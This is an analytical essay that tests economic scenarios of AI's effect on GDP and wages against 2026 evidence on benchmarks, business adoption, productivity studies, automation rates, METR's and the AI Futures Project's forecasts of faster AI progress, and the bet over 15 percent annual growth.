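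Tests on real work also give lower results than benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the coding tasks for running models.

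The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The affected share doesn't require models to meet that standard, because a draft that falls short of it could still save an employee half a day.

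Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks. He compared the time horizons that benchmarks imply with those implied by data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

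At METR's doubling rate, progress would cover a gap of that size, a factor of 33, in about a year and a half. If real work lagged benchmarks by only that long, the extreme scenario's capabilities could still arrive before 2030. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but if he is right, the benchmark time horizon is becoming a less useful guide to how well AI can do the work people do.

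An update of the measure used to set the affected share's starting value would be a better guide to that share. The current measure uses Claude data that end in November 2025. The scenarios imply shares of 0.15, 0.16 and 0.19 at the start of 2027, so an updated figure near 0.19 would point toward the extreme scenario. However, a change in how the researchers count assistance could easily move the measure by more than the gap between the scenarios.

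### How widely businesses use it

The main evidence for a slow start comes from the Census Bureau, which found that the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026.

If the share of firms had followed the same S-shaped curve as diffusion in the scenarios, starting from 18 percent in December, it would have reached about 19 percent by May at the modest scenario's pace, 21 percent at the substantial one's and 23 percent at the extreme one's. The actual figures are closest to the modest scenario. If the share were still 18 percent in mid-2026, the same calculation would put it at about 24, 32 and 40 percent at the start of 2028, far enough apart to help show which scenario is closest.

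This evidence somewhat favors the modest scenario. It doesn't rule out the others, because firms that already use AI could use it for much more of their work without changing the survey's figure.

Use inside AI companies shows how heavily workers can use AI. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, according to OpenAI, and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. But these researchers work for a company that makes the product, and few accountants or office managers are likely to use close to that much by 2030.

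### How much each use saves

The modest scenario assumes that AI's gain per instance stays at 0.30 until 2030. That already looks doubtful for programming and similar work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. This is a speed-up of 1.8 times, or 0.59 in logs, from changing the model alone. In the extreme scenario, the gain rises by only 0.35 between mid-2026 and 2030.

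The task suits AI unusually well because a program's speed is easy to measure. METR also calls the experiment a pilot. The result suggests that the gain can rise quickly on some tasks, but the economic model requires an average across everything AI affects, including work where a newer AI model helps very little.

Estimates of how much AI raises programmers' output depend heavily on what researchers count. In a study of programmers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. If output per programmer rose by these amounts, the gains in logs would be 1.03, which is more than the extreme scenario assumes for 2030, and 0.26, which is less than the modest scenario assumes today.

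The two figures are compatible if writing code is only part of producing a release. People also have to decide what to build, test it and deal with users. Under the model's formula for combining tasks, 2.8 times as much code would raise releases by 30 percent if coding accounted for about 36 percent of the cost and nothing else sped up. In that case, the larger gain is the right one to use for coding, but coding is a smaller share of the work than a reader would assume from the job title. Some of the additional code may also be worth little, which would make the true gain smaller.

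Most of these studies also measure time saved, while the model's gain is a fall in cost. If a researcher paid $2,400 a day also uses $2,400 of AI a day, the cost of each result falls only if output more than doubles. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, and most office workers use far less AI. But for the heaviest users, the cost of AI could offset much of the value of the time saved.

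### How often AI works alone

Korinek and colleagues hold the automation share at 0.50, 0.75 or 0.90 from the beginning, depending on the scenario. A good measurement of today's share could therefore support one scenario over the others before 2028.

Anthropic's data on chat use of Claude support the share assumed in the modest scenario, and its data on companies that build Claude into their software support the share assumed in the substantial scenario. Neither share is close to the extreme scenario's 0.90. A large shift from chat to agents would raise the overall share, and this could be happening without showing up in data that cover each kind of use separately.

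OpenAI's researchers still had to finish or redo more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they gave to agents. So the automation share for such tasks was probably below 0.50 in October, even at a company with unusually heavy use of AI. It would be higher for shorter tasks.

However, the success rate is rising fast. If it kept rising along an S-shaped curve at its pace from March to October, it would reach 90 percent in early 2028. This projection is weak evidence because it rests on only two data points, and people may delegate different tasks as they come to trust the agents. Still, the extreme scenario's automation share looks much more plausible for 2030 than for 2026.

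The results depend heavily on this input. Suppose AI's reach, use and savings in 2030 matched the extreme scenario, but the automation share and the creation of new tasks matched the modest one. At full employment, the paper's exact equations would put GDP about 24 percent and the average wage more than 17 percent above their no-AI paths, with a labor share of 57 percent. With the extreme scenario's own automation share and no new tasks, the average wage would be only about 7 percent above its no-AI path. METR's and Epoch AI's results, in which models do impressive work but fall short on judgment, fit the first combination better than any of the three published scenarios.

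### Forecasts of much faster progress

The strongest evidence for the extreme scenario comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI progress at the company is now about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration.

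Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

The assessment changed the AI Futures Project's views. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world about five months ahead of that scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

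All of the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line puts the superhuman researcher before the end of 2027, and extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up point to mid-2028, although they may overestimate this. The group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate of the current acceleration, gives a median of February 2027. These methods aren't independent, since most use data from the same few companies.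 Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned of possible errors.

If AI could do all white-collar work by 2028, the affected share would be at its ceiling of 0.624 two years before the extreme scenario reaches 0.50. The effect on GDP would then depend on adoption. With the extreme scenario's gain and automation share, the exact equations at full employment put GDP in 2030 about 59 percent above its no-AI path if diffusion is 0.60, and 15 percent above if diffusion is 0.20.

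So someone could accept the AI Futures Project's forecast and still expect the economy in 2030 to be closer to the substantial scenario. Businesses would have to adopt AI slowly even though it could do all their office work, which seems less likely the better AI gets. An AI that capable would probably also save more than 0.80 in logs on each task, and it might remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption, such as having to connect it to a company's existing software.

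### The dispute over double-digit growth

Moll and Imas's September essay gives the example of an economy that becomes ten times richer in 15 years, which assumes that double-digit growth continues. Korinek and colleagues similarly calculate that, at the final growth rate in their extreme scenario, income per person would double every five years, compared with every 35 years over the past century.

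The Anthropic model supports Moll and Imas on lasting growth of this kind. If firms used AI for every instance of cognitive work, with the extreme scenario's gain and automation share, GDP would end up about 2.3 times as high as on the no-AI path at full employment. Growth at the scenario's final rate would use up that gain in a little over six years. Even if AI did all cognitive work for free, GDP would be less than six times its no-AI level, so it could not become ten times its current size within 15 years. The model allows a few years of very fast growth, until there is no cognitive work left to automate.

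People who expect longer explosive growth have two objections to using this model as a limit on growth after 2030. One is that AI will speed up research, including research on AI, as in Davidson and colleagues' model. The other is that robots will take over physical work, which would remove the ceiling. Both objections are reasonable, but they don't show that growth will be explosive. The evidence from 2026 bears mostly on the first. METR's findings suggest that AI is already speeding up AI research, but they come from a single company and from a kind of research that needs no wet laboratories or clinical trials.

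Neither reply addresses Moll's condition that there be no major AI-related cyber incidents, which more capable AI could make more likely.

The August bet by Moll and another skeptic, that US GDP per person won't grow 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033, is about a shorter burst of growth. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 0.154 in logs over the twelve months to the start of 2030. Subtracting 0.0033 for population, using the model's growth of the labor force as a stand-in, leaves 0.1507:

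e^0.1507 − 1 = 16.3 percent

On that measure the skeptics would narrowly lose. But the official growth rate for a calendar year compares that year's average with the previous year's. Because growth in the scenario is still accelerating, the official figure for 2029 would be lower, at 13 to 14 percent per person by rough interpolation. The skeptics would not lose on that figure, but they would lose on the figure for 2030 if growth merely continued at the same pace.

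The result also depends on investment. If the capital supply elasticity were 1 instead of 3, GDP growth in the final year would be only about 11 percent. The extreme scenario needs more than half of the country's output to go into new capital, so this lower figure may be more realistic even if AI develops as the scenario assumes.

The bet breaks even at a 20 percent chance of 15 percent growth by 2033, so the skeptics can be compared with the AI Futures Project. Someone who sees a 35 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 would need to think such AI had at least a 57 percent chance of producing that growth to bet against the skeptics. At 65 percent, the top of the group's range, a 31 percent chance would be enough. Both calculations leave out the chance that such AI arrives after 2027 and still produces the growth by 2033, which would make the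 bet more attractive to the optimists.
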